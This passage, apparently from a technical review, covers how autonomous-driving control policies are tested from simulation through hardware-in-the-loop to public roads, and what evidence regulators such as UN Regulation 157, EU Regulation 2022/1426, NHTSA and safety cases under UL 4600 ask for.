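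Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, propose adding real components step by step. They describe the process for a steering controller with a reinforcement-learning component that avoids pedestrians:

1. The controller drives a mathematical model of the car in simulation.
2. The controller runs on the car's own control computer, while a second computer simulates the car in real time. This adds signal delays and exposes commands that a real car could not follow, such as instant changes of steering. Engineers can also connect real radios.
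3. A real car drives in an empty area but receives sensor data from a virtual road. If it fails to brake for a virtual pedestrian, nobody gets hurt. A real pedestrian can take part from a separate area, with a phone that transmits their movements.
4. The car drives on public roads.

This sequence is most informative if the same frozen policy drives the same scenarios at each of the first three steps. Suppose a policy stops for a pedestrian with a peak deceleration of 4 m/s² in simulation and 6 m/s² in the real car. The simulator is probably missing a delay or its brakes are too strong, and its emergency braking counts are too low. After correcting the simulator, the evaluator has to repeat the earlier tests.

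He et al. installed their policy in a small fleet and showed it driving through dense city traffic. This is good evidence that the policy works with real sensors and controls, but estimating a crash rate also requires the distance driven and the number of crashes, which they do not report.

### What regulators ask for as evidence

Regulators combine several kinds of evidence, since no test before launch can measure the rate of fatal crashes directly. Some rules set exact limits for particular situations. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a rule for a slower car that cuts in. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

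Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where Δv is the difference in speed. At 10 m/s this is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula allows 0.35 s for the car to respond and then assumes braking at 6 m/s².

An evaluator can simulate cut-ins just above this limit at many speeds. The rule requires the car to avoid a collision in every such cut-in, so a policy with a 99.9% success rate would violate it. The regulation also requires the car to record the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, so the manufacturer can compare emergency braking counts from the road with those from simulation.

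The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To show that a vehicle meets this limit through driving tests alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. The regulation therefore also relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests of specific scenarios, simulation, and reports after launch. Manufacturers who use simulation must show that its results are credible, for instance by comparing them with physical tests.

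In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Teoh and colleagues explain that the order at first covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 its thresholds have been closer to those for police reports. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new thresholds. The federal government does not require companies to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

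Developers can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard UL 4600 describes what such an argument should cover. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a system is ready for release, and later checks that decision against crash data from the road.

These rules do not set a general success rate, a maximum number of braking events or a minimum number of training seeds. All three measures can still support specific claims in a safety case:

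| Claim | Evidence from simulation | Evidence from real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The released policy handles cut-ins | Collisions and peak braking in each cut-in scenario, with the number of tests | The same scenarios on a test track |
| The car does not endanger traffic behind it | Emergency braking forced on following drivers | Rear-end crashes and records of emergency manoeuvres |
| The car stays safe when messages fail | Success and collision rates at each level of delay and loss | Tests with real radios, including a complete loss of signal |
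| Retraining will not make the system less safe | Results for every training seed, including the worst | Crash and braking rates for each software release |

For the first three claims, the evaluator tests the exact network that the company will install, together with its safety layer. Seed variance matters for the last claim, because a company that retrains its policy every month puts a new network on the road each time. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, the company can expect about one a year. It then needs a pre-release test that reliably detects such policies, and the safety case must include evidence of the test's reliability.
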